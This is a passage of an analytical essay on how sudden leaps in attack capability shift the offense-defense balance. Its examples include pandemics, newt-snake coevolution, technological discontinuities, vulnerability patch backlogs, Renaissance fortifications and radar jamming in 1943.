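The first human infections with a new pandemic strain were detected in mid-April 2009, and vaccination began in late September. By then, *Message in a bottle* reports, the virus was in more than 200 countries and laboratories had confirmed over 400,000 cases. Those five months are close to what manufacturers need for a routine update, but a response is complete only when the answer is in place everywhere, and vaccination had only started. The same delay does much less harm against ordinary drift, because people keep some of their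 immunity while they wait. By the response-time test, drift is therefore usually ordinary growth, and the 2009 strain was a leap.

The line between the two is not always sharp, because drift is uneven. The virus changes little in some years and suddenly in others. In American data from 1997 to 2019, *Antigenic drift and subtype interference shape A(H3N2) epidemic dynamics* found larger and more intense H3N2 epidemics in seasons when the virus had changed more. However, how much H1N1, another influenza subtype, was circulating affected these epidemics even more than the changes in the virus did. So the damage depends only partly on how much the attacker gains.

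Influenza also gives a rough frequency of sudden leaps. *The need for novel influenza vaccines in low- and middle-income countries* lists four pandemics in about a century, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. If pandemics occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years is about 33%, and the chance of none in twenty years is about 45%. Twenty years without a pandemic is therefore very weak evidence about whether another is coming.

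### The snakes that got away

Garter snakes on the west coast of North America eat newts that carry tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison. The most poisonous newts contain enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared the two species at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the poison in the newts' skin and used earlier trials in which researchers injected snakes with the poison and timed them on a racetrack. They called a place mismatched if an average snake would keep more than 85% of its normal speed after eating even the most poisonous local newt, or less than 15% after eating even the least poisonous one.

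Ten of the 28 places were mismatched, and the snakes were ahead at all ten. The life-dinner principle predicts the opposite. One possible reason is that a snake may die if it swallows a newt that is too poisonous, so it risks its life as well as a meal.

Only four of the ten places look like the result of a leap. The newts there are moderately to highly poisonous and the snakes are the most resistant known, which suggests that both sides escalated until the snakes got far ahead. At the other six, the newts have little or no poison and the snakes are only about as resistant as their ancestors were, so there was probably never a race. The four places lie in just two regions and their snakes are related. Hanifin and colleagues think the snakes escaped the arms race once or possibly twice. Counting every mismatch as a leap would therefore have overstated the number of leaps at least fivefold.

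The leap may have needed very little genetic change. Tetrodotoxin blocks a protein in nerves and muscles, and at one of the four places, a change to a single amino acid in that protein explains the snakes' extreme resistance. A mutation with such a large effect could have spread quickly, but the speed is an inference because nobody observed the spread.

The catch-up formula does not fit how the newts responded. Once every snake can safely eat every newt, a little more poison no longer saves a newt's life, so predation by snakes stops favouring more poisonous newts. The newts' d falls to zero just when they are furthest behind. Human defenders usually try harder after a defeat, but only if they know about it, so a company that never discovers a break-in may not strengthen its defences either. There is also little sign that the two species disarm afterwards. If they did, there should be mismatched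 places with intermediate levels of poison and resistance, and Hanifin and colleagues found none.

Later work makes it less certain that the newts were adapting to the snakes. Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020), in *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution is closely matched to prey population structure*, sampled nine sites in Washington and Oregon, where poison and resistance matched well. The snakes' resistance had clearly adapted to the local newts. But differences in the newts' poison matched how closely related the newt populations were better than they matched the resistance of the local snakes. Some mismatches elsewhere may therefore reflect the newts' ancestry rather than a lost arms race.

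### Counting jumps in technology

The research group AI Impacts made the broadest count of sudden jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers collected suspected jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then looked for related measures with enough historical data, such as the height of the tallest building or the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. This gave them 38 trends.

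The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. At that rate, a new record today should be about 610. If it is 800 instead, that is 100 years of progress in 5, so the record is 95 years early. The researchers also judged whether each jump was clearly out of line with the earlier trend or the trend was too messy to tell.

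| | At least 10 years early | At least 100 years early | At least 100 years early and clearly off the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (out of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The 14 jumps in the last column came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a new superconductor in 1987.

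On average, each trend had about one large, clear jump per thousand years. At that rate, a defender who depended on 20 unrelated trends would have an 18% chance of facing at least one such jump in a decade. The researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. However, some trends go back thousands of years with little data, which lowers the yearly rate. Most of the jumps they found happened after 1800.

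AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress, which is J/g in the notation used above. A defender's time to catch up is instead J/(d − g). With J = 6 and d = 3, a trend that grows by 1 unit a year gives a jump of 6 years, which takes 3 years to close. If the trend is very slow, growing by 0.01 a year, the same jump counts as 600 years but takes only about 2 years to close. Conversely, a jump too small for AI Impacts to count can still be a leap. One chess program in 2008 was only four years ahead of its trend, but a four-year lead in breaking into computers would be a disaster for defenders.

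The size of a leap depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of a steady or exponential trend in ship sizes. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and against a curve that fits that growth, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

A jump in one feature may not make a weapon more effective. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 227 years of progress. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. Grace found that features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Defenders care about how often attacks succeed, which depends on many features together and probably changes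 more smoothly.

More worrying, progress may also speed up after a jump. The pace of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a defender who has just faced a leap should expect attacks to improve faster afterwards too. This is the case in which catching up takes six years or more instead of three.

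### The jump to nuclear weapons

The atomic bomb was the largest jump in weaponry. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

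Nuclear weapons hardly lowered the cost of explosive power at first. AI Impacts estimates that the early bombs cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent at 2014 prices, or $111,000 including development. TNT had cost around $10,500 a ton in 1920. The estimates are rough, and the comparison understates the cost of conventional bombs because it counts only their explosive. Even so, someone tracking explosive power per dollar might have seen no jump.

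For a country under attack, it was still an enormous leap. If air defences shoot down nine bombers in ten, and 100 attack with 5 tons of ordinary explosive each, 10 get through and drop 50 tons. If each bomber instead carries a 20-kiloton atomic bomb, the ten that get through drop the equivalent of 200,000 tons. The defences are now almost useless, though they still shoot down the same share of bombers. To hold the damage to the equivalent of 50 tons, they would have to let through only one bomber in 40,000.

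The atomic bomb combined several sources of leaps. Fission was a new source of energy, and the United States developed the bomb in secret and spent about $23 billion on it in 2018 prices. There was some warning, though. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to think such weapons plausible from about 1939, so the basic idea was public six years before anyone used one.

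### Does the balance ever move?

Jumps in technology might matter little if the other side soon catches up. Tabarrok (2023) argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that there is little historical evidence of large changes in the balance, even after technological revolutions. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither overrun the internet nor been stopped. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year between 1980 and 2020, roughly in line with the economy and the growing share of it that was online. The cost of reading a human genome fell about a millionfold with no noticeable change in biological attacks. Armies went from swords to airstrikes between 1400 and 2013, but the share of people killed in war showed almost no long-run trend.

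Tabarrok tentatively suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. Another reason to expect stability is that greater danger justifies greater spending. If cheap drones threaten a port worth £1 billion, its owners will buy any protection that costs less than the damage they expect. But the port is exposed until they build it.

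Long averages easily hide brief periods when one side is vulnerable. A five-year war takes up less than 1% of the period from 1400 to 2013. Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, points out that a temporary advantage has often been enough for one state to conquer or destroy another, and the losers gain nothing if the balance later returns. Cullen adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict in the data killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several have done so in each century since. One reader of the essay replied that wars may have become deadlier by this measure only because they involve more of the world at once. By that reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it barely affected the world total.

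Deaths are also a poor measure of the balance. Theorists expect more wars when attack is easy and longer wars when defence is strong, as in the First World War, so deaths could rise in either case. Tabarrok's genome figures have a similar weakness, since reading a virus's genes is only a small part of making a weapon from it.

There may be no single balance to measure. Cullen notes that the term usually describes two particular opponents and a particular piece of territory. A country might easily keep an army out of its capital but ruin itself trying to keep that army out of all its territory. Software that imitates voices helps people defraud pensioners much more than it helps a spy shut down a power station. The average across all contests can stay level while one of them changes completely. The same objection applies to claims that a new technology will favour attackers everywhere.

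Past stability may also have depended on how slowly attacks developed. Suppose attackers improve by 1 unit a day and defenders take 60 days to respond. Defenders spend 50 of those days finding the problem and writing a fix, which better tools can speed up. People need the other 10 days to test and install the fix, however good the tools are. Now suppose both sides get the same better tools.

| Speed of both sides' tools | Attackers' gain per day | Days to respond | Gap |
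|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 50 + 10 = 60 | 60 |
| 10 times as fast | 10 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 150 |
| 100 times as fast | 100 | 0.5 + 10 = 10.5 | 1,050 |

Defenders respond faster in each row but still fall further behind, because the ten days of testing and installation, a small part of the delay at first, become nearly all of it. If testing and installation sped up by the same factor as the tools, the gap would stay at 60 in every row. Tabarrok's history is reassuring to the extent that defenders can speed up every step of their response, including the steps people still do by hand.

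## How a leap turns into damage before defences catch up

The fifth premise is that a leap keeps causing damage until defences catch up, and that some of the damage is permanent. An attack that works for a year can ruin a company, and so do far more harm than a much more powerful one that works for only an afternoon.

A week's damage is the number of successful attacks times the average harm each one does. The total is the sum over the exposure window, the period when the attack works and no effective defence is in place. If thieves take £20,000 from each of five companies a week for eight weeks, the total is £800,000, and closing the window after four weeks would halve it. A fast response matters even more when an attack is spreading. If one attack succeeds in the first week and the number doubles every week, there are 255 in eight weeks but only 15 in the first four, so closing the window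 after four weeks would prevent 94% of the damage.

### Where the time goes

A defender needs time to notice a new attack, understand it, design an answer, test it and put it in place everywhere. Money shortens some of these steps much more than others.

Noticing an attack depends largely on having people to look for it. Lohn says that defenders can record almost anything that happens on their networks, but that the resulting alerts can overwhelm the people who read them. Small companies can't pay for round-the-clock staff as large ones do.

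A leap can also make attacks harder to notice. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails until someone in a company clicks. Sending more emails raises the chance of a click, but also the chance that somebody reports them. Using rough figures for ordinary phishing, the model estimates that an attacker does best by sending 26 emails, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If a machine can write emails as convincing as those a skilled person tailors to each victim, the best number falls to nine and the chance rises to 84%. To bring that chance back down to 28%, automatic filters would have to catch 25% of the emails instead of 1%.

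Understanding an attack and designing a response take skilled people, and a company can hire them or give them better tools. These steps are often quick already. In the data that Lohn and Jackson used, 78% of software flaws had a patch before the flaw became public. They fitted a curve to the rest, and it implies that half of those had a patch within about ten days.

Testing is harder to hurry, because a bad update can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses in many industries. More computers can run more tests at once, but they can't quickly reveal a fault that takes a month to appear.

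Deployment usually takes longest. Someone has to install the update on every machine, and a hospital can't restart its systems whenever a patch arrives. Lohn adds that defenders need more approvals than attackers do, for example to buy a new tool or wipe an infected computer. Relaxing these rules in advance may save more time than hiring more staff. A company could, for instance, let its staff install new versions of an approved product without asking again.

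To compare these delays, Lohn and Jackson considered flaws that become public before a patch is ready. For each day, they multiplied the share of systems still unpatched by the chance that someone had written an exploit, a program that uses the flaw. The result is the share of systems attackers could break into, which peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. By their formulas, the share after a year would be about 6% if every patch existed from the first day, and under 1% if patches took just as long to write but people installed them five times as fast. The timings come from studies published between 2015 and 2018, so the exact figures are out of date, but faster installation probably still helps more than faster patch writing.

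Attackers need time too, and any time they save lengthens the exposure window. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, measures the window as the time a repair takes minus the time attackers take to write a reliable exploit. If a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 25, the system is exposed for 5 days. If better tools cut the exploit time to 5 days, the system is exposed for 25 days, even though the repair still takes 30.

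*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, broke into a real system in under four hours and then compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Few companies can test and install a patch in four hours. Until the patch is installed, their best option is a stopgap, such as disconnecting the program from the internet.

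### How a backlog grows and clears

Most companies have many flaws to fix at once, so each new one has to wait. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (2026) criticises recent AI-assisted approaches for assuming that defenders patch flaws immediately, which leaves out the backlog of known flaws.

Suppose a new search tool uncovers 60 flaws a week for 10 weeks, then 10 a week. The company fixes 12 a week at first, then 30 a week once extra staff arrive at the end of week 10. The backlog grows by 48 a week to a peak of 480, then shrinks by 20 a week and clears after 24 more weeks. On a graph, the backlog forms a triangle 480 flaws high and 34 weeks wide. Its area is the total exposure, 8,160 flaw-weeks, where one flaw-week is one flaw left open for a week. If attackers exploit 0.5% of the open flaws each week, they exploit about 41 in all.

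| What changes | Peak backlog | Weeks to clear after the surge | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 480 | 24 | 41 |
| The company fixes 24 a week from the start | 360 | 18 | 25 |
| It does the same extra work in weeks 11 to 20 instead | 480 | 18 | 31 |
| Attackers can't use the flaws for the first 10 weeks | 480 | 24 | 29 |
| The extra staff arrive four weeks late | 480 | 28 | 49 |
| Flaws keep surfacing at 25 a week after the surge | 480 | 96 | 127 |

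Fixing 24 flaws a week from the start takes 120 extra fixes during the surge and prevents 16 break-ins. The same 120 fixes prevent only 10 if they start after the surge, because by then hundreds of flaws have been open for weeks. A company with spare staff when the surge begins therefore prevents more break-ins than one that has to find the same number of people later. Keeping attackers out for the first ten weeks prevents about 12 break-ins without any extra fixes, which is the idea behind giving defenders early access to new AI models.

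The outcome depends most on how many new flaws are found each week after the surge. If the number is 25, a team that can fix 30 has only five fixes a week to spare for the backlog, which lasts almost two years. Whether a surge fades depends on what caused it. Lohn and Jackson estimate that a simple automated tool finds about 85 flaws in a program in its first week but almost none after a few months. A crowd of human researchers starts at about 6 a week and, by their formula, still finds about one a week after a year. An AI system as inventive as the crowd and ten times as fast would still find about 12 a week at that point.

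The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous. If a tenth of them instead carried 90% of the risk, about six of these would surface each week during the surge. A team that could recognise them could fix them all immediately, even if it could fix only 12 flaws a week. Attackers would then exploit about 5 flaws instead of 41, although the backlog would be just as long. But sorting flaws also takes effort, and in Faghani's model the quality of sorting falls when reports arrive faster than staff can assess them. A surge can therefore leave the company unable to prioritise when it most needs to.

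The average repair time can also be misleading. If a company fixes 99 flaws in one week each and leaves another open for 200 weeks, that one flaw accounts for two-thirds of the exposure. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, examined more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024 and found that very long repair times were not rare. In a simulation based on these records, they cut the average number of open flaws by over 90% by changing when patching effort was available, without raising the total budget. Engineers' time is harder to shift in practice than in a simulation, but the result supports the point about slack.

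### What happens when both sides speed up

Two of the 2026 papers appear to show that the damage changes even when AI makes attackers and defenders faster by the same factor, but the speedup applies to different things in each paper.

Yun and colleagues model the open flaws in a system as a queue. In one example, 5 new flaws surface per unit of time and the defender can patch 2.5. Attackers exploit each open flaw at a constant rate. When the rates at which flaws surface, are patched and are exploited all quadruple, the backlog of open flaws stays the same size, but successful attacks rise from 2.06 per unit of time to 8.24.

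When flaws, exploitation and patching all speed up fourfold, each flaw is as likely as before to end in a break-in, but four times as many flaws surface each week, so break-ins also quadruple. According to the paper's introduction, successful attacks can rise "superlinearly" even when both sides speed up equally, but in this example they rise exactly in proportion. They rise faster, to 13.23, only when flaws and exploitation speed up and the patching rate stays the same. The published rates are a little low, though this doesn't affect the factor of four. If 5 flaws surface each week and the defender patches at most 2.5, at least 2.5 must end in exploitation once the backlog is steady.

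An equal speed-up of attack and defence does harm in this model only if flaws also surface faster. If only patching and exploitation speed up fourfold, the defender can patch 10 flaws per unit of time while 5 surface. With that spare capacity, successful attacks fall to about 0.1 by the same equations. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the supply of flaws eventually runs out, but a company that keeps adding new code can't rely on that.

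Cosandal and colleagues account for attackers attracting other attackers, which Yun and colleagues leave out. When someone finds a way to use a flaw, others copy it. The number of attackers working on a flaw grows at the rate at which each attracts others, minus the rate at which each carries out an exploit and leaves. Meanwhile, the defender has to discover the flaw and then patch it, with other flaws ahead of it in the queue. Net patching is the rate at which the defender can patch flaws minus the rate at which new ones appear.

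In the main model, the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if attacker growth is slower than both discovery and net patching. Suppose attackers grow at a rate of 0.15 a week and the defender discovers flaws at a rate of 0.25 a week. After ten weeks, the number of attackers on an open flaw has grown by a factor of e^1.5, or 4.5, but only e^−2.5, or 8%, of the flaws remain undiscovered by the defender. The product of the two is 0.37, and it keeps shrinking. If attackers instead grow at 0.55 and the defender discovers flaws at 0.5, the growth factor after ten weeks is 245, the undiscovered share is 0.7%, and the product is 1.65 and keeps rising. The few flaws that stay hidden longest then attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw is infinite.

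Cosandal and colleagues double the rates at which attackers arrive on their own and attract others, and the rates at which the defender discovers and patches flaws. They don't change the rate at which new flaws appear or the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. Changing other combinations of rates in their formula gives very different answers.

| What doubles | Attacker growth | Discovery | Net patching | Expected exploits per flaw |
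|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attacker arrivals and attraction, discovery and patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no limit |
| All of those, and the rate at which attackers exploit and leave | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| Every rate, including the appearance of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

When attackers attract others twice as fast but leave at the same rate, their growth rate more than triples, from 0.15 to 0.55, and exceeds the rate of discovery. When every rate doubles, discovery and net patching are still faster than attacker growth, and the number of exploits per flaw stays at 34. But flaws appear twice as often, so there are twice as many exploits a week, which agrees with Yun and colleagues.

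The 6.6 figure depends on the assumption that each attacker exploits a flaw once and then leaves, so faster attackers have less time to attract others. That may not hold for a gang that stays and sells its method. The number of exploits also can't really be unlimited, because there are only so many attackers and targets. Cosandal and colleagues also describe a version in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the expected number then always stays finite. The more useful lesson is that a defender should put effort into whichever is slower, discovery or net patching. Cosandal and colleagues prove that, given a fixed total to divide between the two, making them equal minimises the damage.

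### When one break-in leads to another

So far we have assumed that break-ins don't spread. In a real company, an intruder who gets into one computer can often use its passwords and connections to reach others. Faghani models this as a network in which each system has a backlog, and a larger backlog makes a system easier to break into from its neighbours. Break-ins keep spreading if each one causes more than one other on average before the defender contains it, and die out if the average is below one.

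Suppose each system connects to ten others and a break-in lasts a week on average. An intruder in one system would reach each neighbour with a 20% chance if that neighbour were wide open. In Faghani's model, a backlog of B flaws reduces this to 20% of

1 − e^(−0.55B)

With one open flaw per system, each break-in causes 10 × 0.2 × 0.42 ≈ 0.85 others, and an average chain ends after six or seven systems. If the backlog doubles to two open flaws per system, each break-in causes 1.33 others and the chain can run through the whole network. Containing each break-in in half a week would cut the 1.33 to 0.67. Segmentation, which means separating the systems, would do the same if it made each connection half as useful to an intruder.

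In Faghani's simulations of a 260-system network with a few heavily connected hubs, doubling repair capacity limited the spread more than segmentation did. The share of systems compromised, weighted by their importance, was 0.657 with doubled repair capacity, 0.828 with segmentation that weakened every connection by 60%, and 0.623 with both. These results don't support the abstract's claim that segmentation can limit the spread in such networks better than faster repair alone.

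Segmentation may do badly in the simulation because the attacks are so severe. Even with both measures, attackers had compromised a fifth of the network, again weighted by importance, within three of the 70 time steps, and in the model a compromised system never recovers. Segmentation can't do much when intruders break into most systems directly. The simulation also uses invented networks, so it is weak evidence about which measure a particular company should choose.

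### When the balance does not return

Some losses remain even after defenders fix the vulnerability. People can't change a stolen medical history as they can a stolen password, and the thief still knows what it contains. Suppose each leap leads to the theft of a random fifth of a country's medical records. After five leaps, thieves would have about two-thirds of them, even if defenders caught up every time.

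Lohn notes that cyberattacks have mostly had small and reversible effects, but he warns against relying on that record, since the most capable states have been at relative peace with one another and may have held back. In principle, an attack on computers could poison a water supply or destroy a power generator. Defenders can limit the worst case by keeping some things out of an attacker's reach, such as offline backups or paper ballots.

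A leap can also damage the defender's ability to respond. The company described earlier has a backlog of 480 flaws, which leads to 2.4 break-ins a week, and its team can fix 30 flaws a week while 10 new ones surface. If clearing up after each break-in takes as much work as fixing ten flaws, the clean-up takes the time of 24 fixes a week. The team can then fix only 6 of the 10 flaws needed to keep pace, so the backlog grows and break-ins become more frequent.

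The tipping point in this example is a backlog of 400. Below that the company recovers, and above it the backlog keeps growing until something else changes. If the team could fix 35 a week instead of 30, the tipping point would be 500, and the company would recover from a backlog of 480 instead of falling further behind, although recovery would take more than a year. In practice, a company that was falling behind would probably shut down some services or bring in outside help, but help is harder to find when a leap has hit every company at once.

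Routine efficiency measures, taken long before any attack, can weaken a defender's ability to respond to one. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which nobody can drive home after someone hacks its software. People who stop operating equipment by hand also lose the skill to do it. A power company that once sent engineers to work the switches manually may no longer have anyone on staff who knows how.

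### What holds attackers back

Attackers face limits too, and a leap in finding flaws doesn't remove all of them. In the backlog example, attackers exploit as many as 2.4 flaws a week at the peak, but a gang that has to negotiate each ransom by hand might manage only one victim a week. That limit would reduce the total from 41 exploited flaws to about 27. Software that negotiates ransoms would remove the limit.

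Time limits attackers as well as defenders. Lohn points out that a campaign has several stages, and that one slow stage is enough to keep the whole campaign slow. One explanation for the modest role of Russian cyberattacks in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine is that the attackers had too little time to prepare. Faster tools would help attackers who must act in time to support an invasion more than they would help a thief who can wait.

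A more general limit comes from layered defences, such as a firewall, then a password, then software that looks for unusual behaviour. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculated how well layers hold up against huge numbers of attacks. If each attack has a chance p of getting past any one layer, there are n layers, and N attacks are independent of each other, the probability that at least one gets through is

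1 − (1 − p^n)^N

With layers that each fail 43% of the time, the results are as follows.

| Layers | At least one of 1,000 attacks gets through | At least one of 100,000 attacks gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | almost certain |
| 15 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 0.5% |

Adding ten layers of defence more than offsets a hundredfold increase in attacks, even though each layer is weak. This is a strong reason for optimism if AI mainly gives attackers more attempts, but it is less reassuring if AI also makes each attempt better. With 15 layers, raising each layer's failure rate from 43% to 60% does as much harm as multiplying the number of attacks by about 150.

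The calculation also assumes that layers fail independently. If one attack in 10,000 obtains an administrator's password that opens every layer, at least one of 100,000 attacks will almost certainly succeed, however many layers the defender adds. Attacks can also bypass most layers when the target has to be open to the public. Lohn mentions Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private information directly from websites' servers.

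Some layers of defence are meant to slow attackers down until the defender catches them. If both sides speed up equally, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more attempts in a week. Suppose an attack has a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting past ten such layers before anyone notices. A thousand attempts then give a 4% chance of at least one break-in, and ten thousand give a 37% chance. Lohn's formula suggests that three more layers would reduce that 37% to about 2%.

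Lohn then considers attackers who learn, so that once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken for that attacker. In his main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a layer and a 5% chance of alerting the defender, who removes the attacker and repairs everything. Lohn puts the chance of at least one break-in at under 5%.

That figure is much too low, because the formula uses the average number of attempts for every attacker, and some attackers are lucky. If attackers have about an even chance of breaking each layer before they are caught, about one in 22,000 will get past all 15, so among 100,000 attackers at least one almost certainly will. By this calculation, the defender needs 22 layers to get the chance of any attacker succeeding below 5%.

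Lohn's broader point still holds, since defending against 100,000 attackers takes only seven more layers. But if a new kind of attack halves the chance of being caught, even 22 layers will almost certainly fail. Layers therefore protect better against a leap in the number of attacks than against a leap in stealth.

Fear of reprisal restrains some attackers. A government risks sanctions or military retaliation, and Lohn suggests that even criminals protected by their governments probably know that this protection has limits. But that fear didn't prevent the attack on the Colonial pipeline, which carries fuel in the United States, or attacks on hospitals and electricity grids. Terrorists have less reason to hold back, and Lohn notes that their main limit so far has been a lack of skill. A tool that supplies the skill would remove that limit.

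## Past leaps and how balance returned, or did not

After a leap, the side that fell behind may catch up, the side that got ahead may slip back, or one side may give up or die out. The five cases below, three from war and two from disease, include all of these outcomes.

### Guns against walls

In 1494 a French army marched into Italy with artillery that could keep up with its troops. Italian towns still relied on medieval walls, which were built more to keep out climbers than to withstand cannon. *L'organizzazione militare della repubblica di Siena, 1524-1555* (Pessina, 2022), a history of the Sienese republic's armed forces, describes city walls 6 to 10 metres high but only 1 to 1.5 metres thick, which made them easy to knock down. Siena's towers were also unsuitable for guns that could fire back.

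The French had remarkable successes at first. Some 70 years of intermittent war followed, and Italy came out of it divided and manipulated by foreign powers, according to *Scholarly study of war in 16th century*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of a book on Siena's defences.

Defenders answered the guns with the bastion, a thick platform that juts out from a wall and carries guns of its own. Gunners on one bastion can fire along the wall towards the next, so attackers can't shelter at the foot of the wall. Historians disagree about how new the design was. Pessina sides with Michael Mallett, who argued that Italians had introduced bastions before 1500. If Mallett is right, the design existed within a few years of the invasion and perhaps before it.

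Siena had no bastions at the start of the sixteenth century. In 1526 Florentine and papal guns bombarded the city for several days, and the defenders could not return fire. The next year the republic hired the architect Baldassarre Peruzzi, who planned to build five new bastions and renovate three older ones. Builders finished the work at the end of 1531, which was 37 years after the French invasion. Smaller towns waited longer. Torrita received 150 scudi for its defences in about 1529 and was still building in 1536, and Grosseto did not begin its six bastions until 1552.

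So most of the delay came from putting a known solution in place everywhere, which is also the slowest step in most software repairs. Lack of money was one reason, and secrecy may have been another. *Defending Renaissance Italy*, a thesis on the period's military engineers, reports that fear of plagiarism contributed to a shortage of printed books on fortification. People also undid some of the work. In Siena, residents cut so many doors and windows through the city walls that the government kept ordering them to brick up the openings.

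### Did the bastions ruin Siena?

Pessina went through the Republic of Siena's accounts and disputes the claim that it ruined itself by building fortifications. The historian Judith Hook made that claim in 1977, Geoffrey Parker repeated it in his history of the period's military revolution, and Siena is the standard example of a state ruined this way. The largest of Peruzzi's bastions cost 2,000 scudi, and a small earth one at the port of Talamone cost 50. The city's treasury spent 70,000 scudi in 1529, the highest yearly figure that survives. In the republic's last war, the king of France paid for most of the fighting, sending 80,000 scudi for soldiers' wages in April 1554 alone.

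These examples show that individual bastions were affordable, but not what the whole programme cost. Pessina also reports that the official in charge of the walls had a budget of about 15,000 scudi in 1528, more than a fifth of the treasury's spending in that highest year. He agrees that the republic was close to bankruptcy. It minted copper coins to pay for Peruzzi's bastions, and in the 1530s it sold pardons to murderers to pay for repairs to one collapsed stretch of wall. The building was probably a heavy burden on a poor state, but not the cause of its fall.

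The new defences worked. Spanish and Florentine troops besieged Siena from January 1554. They greatly outnumbered the defenders, but every attempt to storm the city failed. Siena surrendered in April 1555 because it had run out of food, after a siege that History of War's *Siege of Siena, January 1553- April 1555* puts at fifteen months. It then became part of the duchy of Cosimo de' Medici, the ruler of Florence.

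Pessina blames diplomacy for the defeat. In 1553 the Sienese and their French allies held the town of Montalcino against a siege. The emperor, Charles V, then offered peace, but their success had made them overconfident and they refused. Past success similarly misled the computer firms that Barnett studied.

David Parrott, another historian whom Pessina discusses, argues that fortresses were useless to small states without a large army in the field, and that these states should have spent the money on mercenaries instead. Siena's fate partly supports him. Its walls held for months after its allies lost the battle of Marciano in 1554, but no army came to relieve it. Bastions had restored the balance between guns and walls, but a patient attacker could still starve a city.

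### Metal strips over Hamburg

By 1943 British bombers and German night fighters had been adapting to each other for years. The German general Josef Kammhuber had set up a chain of radar "boxes" along the coast by 1941, according to Back to Normandy, a website on the air war. In each box, controllers on the ground tracked a bomber by radar and steered a fighter towards it. Fighters later carried their own radar. The system suited the raids it faced, but nearly every step depended on radar.

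The British could jam German radar with Window, strips of metal-coated paper cut to about half the radar's wavelength. A falling cloud of these strips returned so many echoes that operators couldn't pick out the bombers.

The RAF held Window back for more than a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah*. In a passage reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, said he had asked for Window for many months, but the Air Ministry feared that the Germans would use it against British radar. German engineers had tested their own version, Düppel, and by most accounts their superiors hid it for the same reason.

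Both sides were probably right to hesitate to use Window, because the enemy could pick up the strips and copy them. By July 1943 this mattered less to Britain, because Germany had few bombers to drop strips of its own. Webster and Frankland (1961), in the British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*, say that German air attacks had practically ceased by the start of that year.

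On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg and 12 failed to return, a loss of 1.5%. Bomber Command had usually lost between 4% and 5% of its bombers on raids over the Ruhr in the preceding months. Crews normally flew 30 raids before they could rest. About 25% of crews would survive 30 raids at a loss rate of 4.5%, compared with about 64% at 1.5%.

Three more large raids followed within just over a week, and one of them started a firestorm. Most estimates of the death toll in Hamburg are between 35,000 and 45,000. Window made the raids safer for the bombers, but hot, dry weather and better navigation equipment also contributed to the destruction. Webster and Frankland also stress the growth of the force, from just over 500 aircraft available on an average day in January 1943 to 974 in March 1944.

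### How the night fighters recovered

Bomber losses soon rose again. Between 23 August and 4 September, the RAF lost 125 aircraft in 1,669 flights during three raids on Berlin. At that rate, 7.5%, only one crew in ten would survive 30 raids. Berlin was further away than Hamburg, which gave the fighters more time, so the comparison exaggerates the recovery of the defences. But the German defences were clearly dangerous again five weeks after Window first blinded them.

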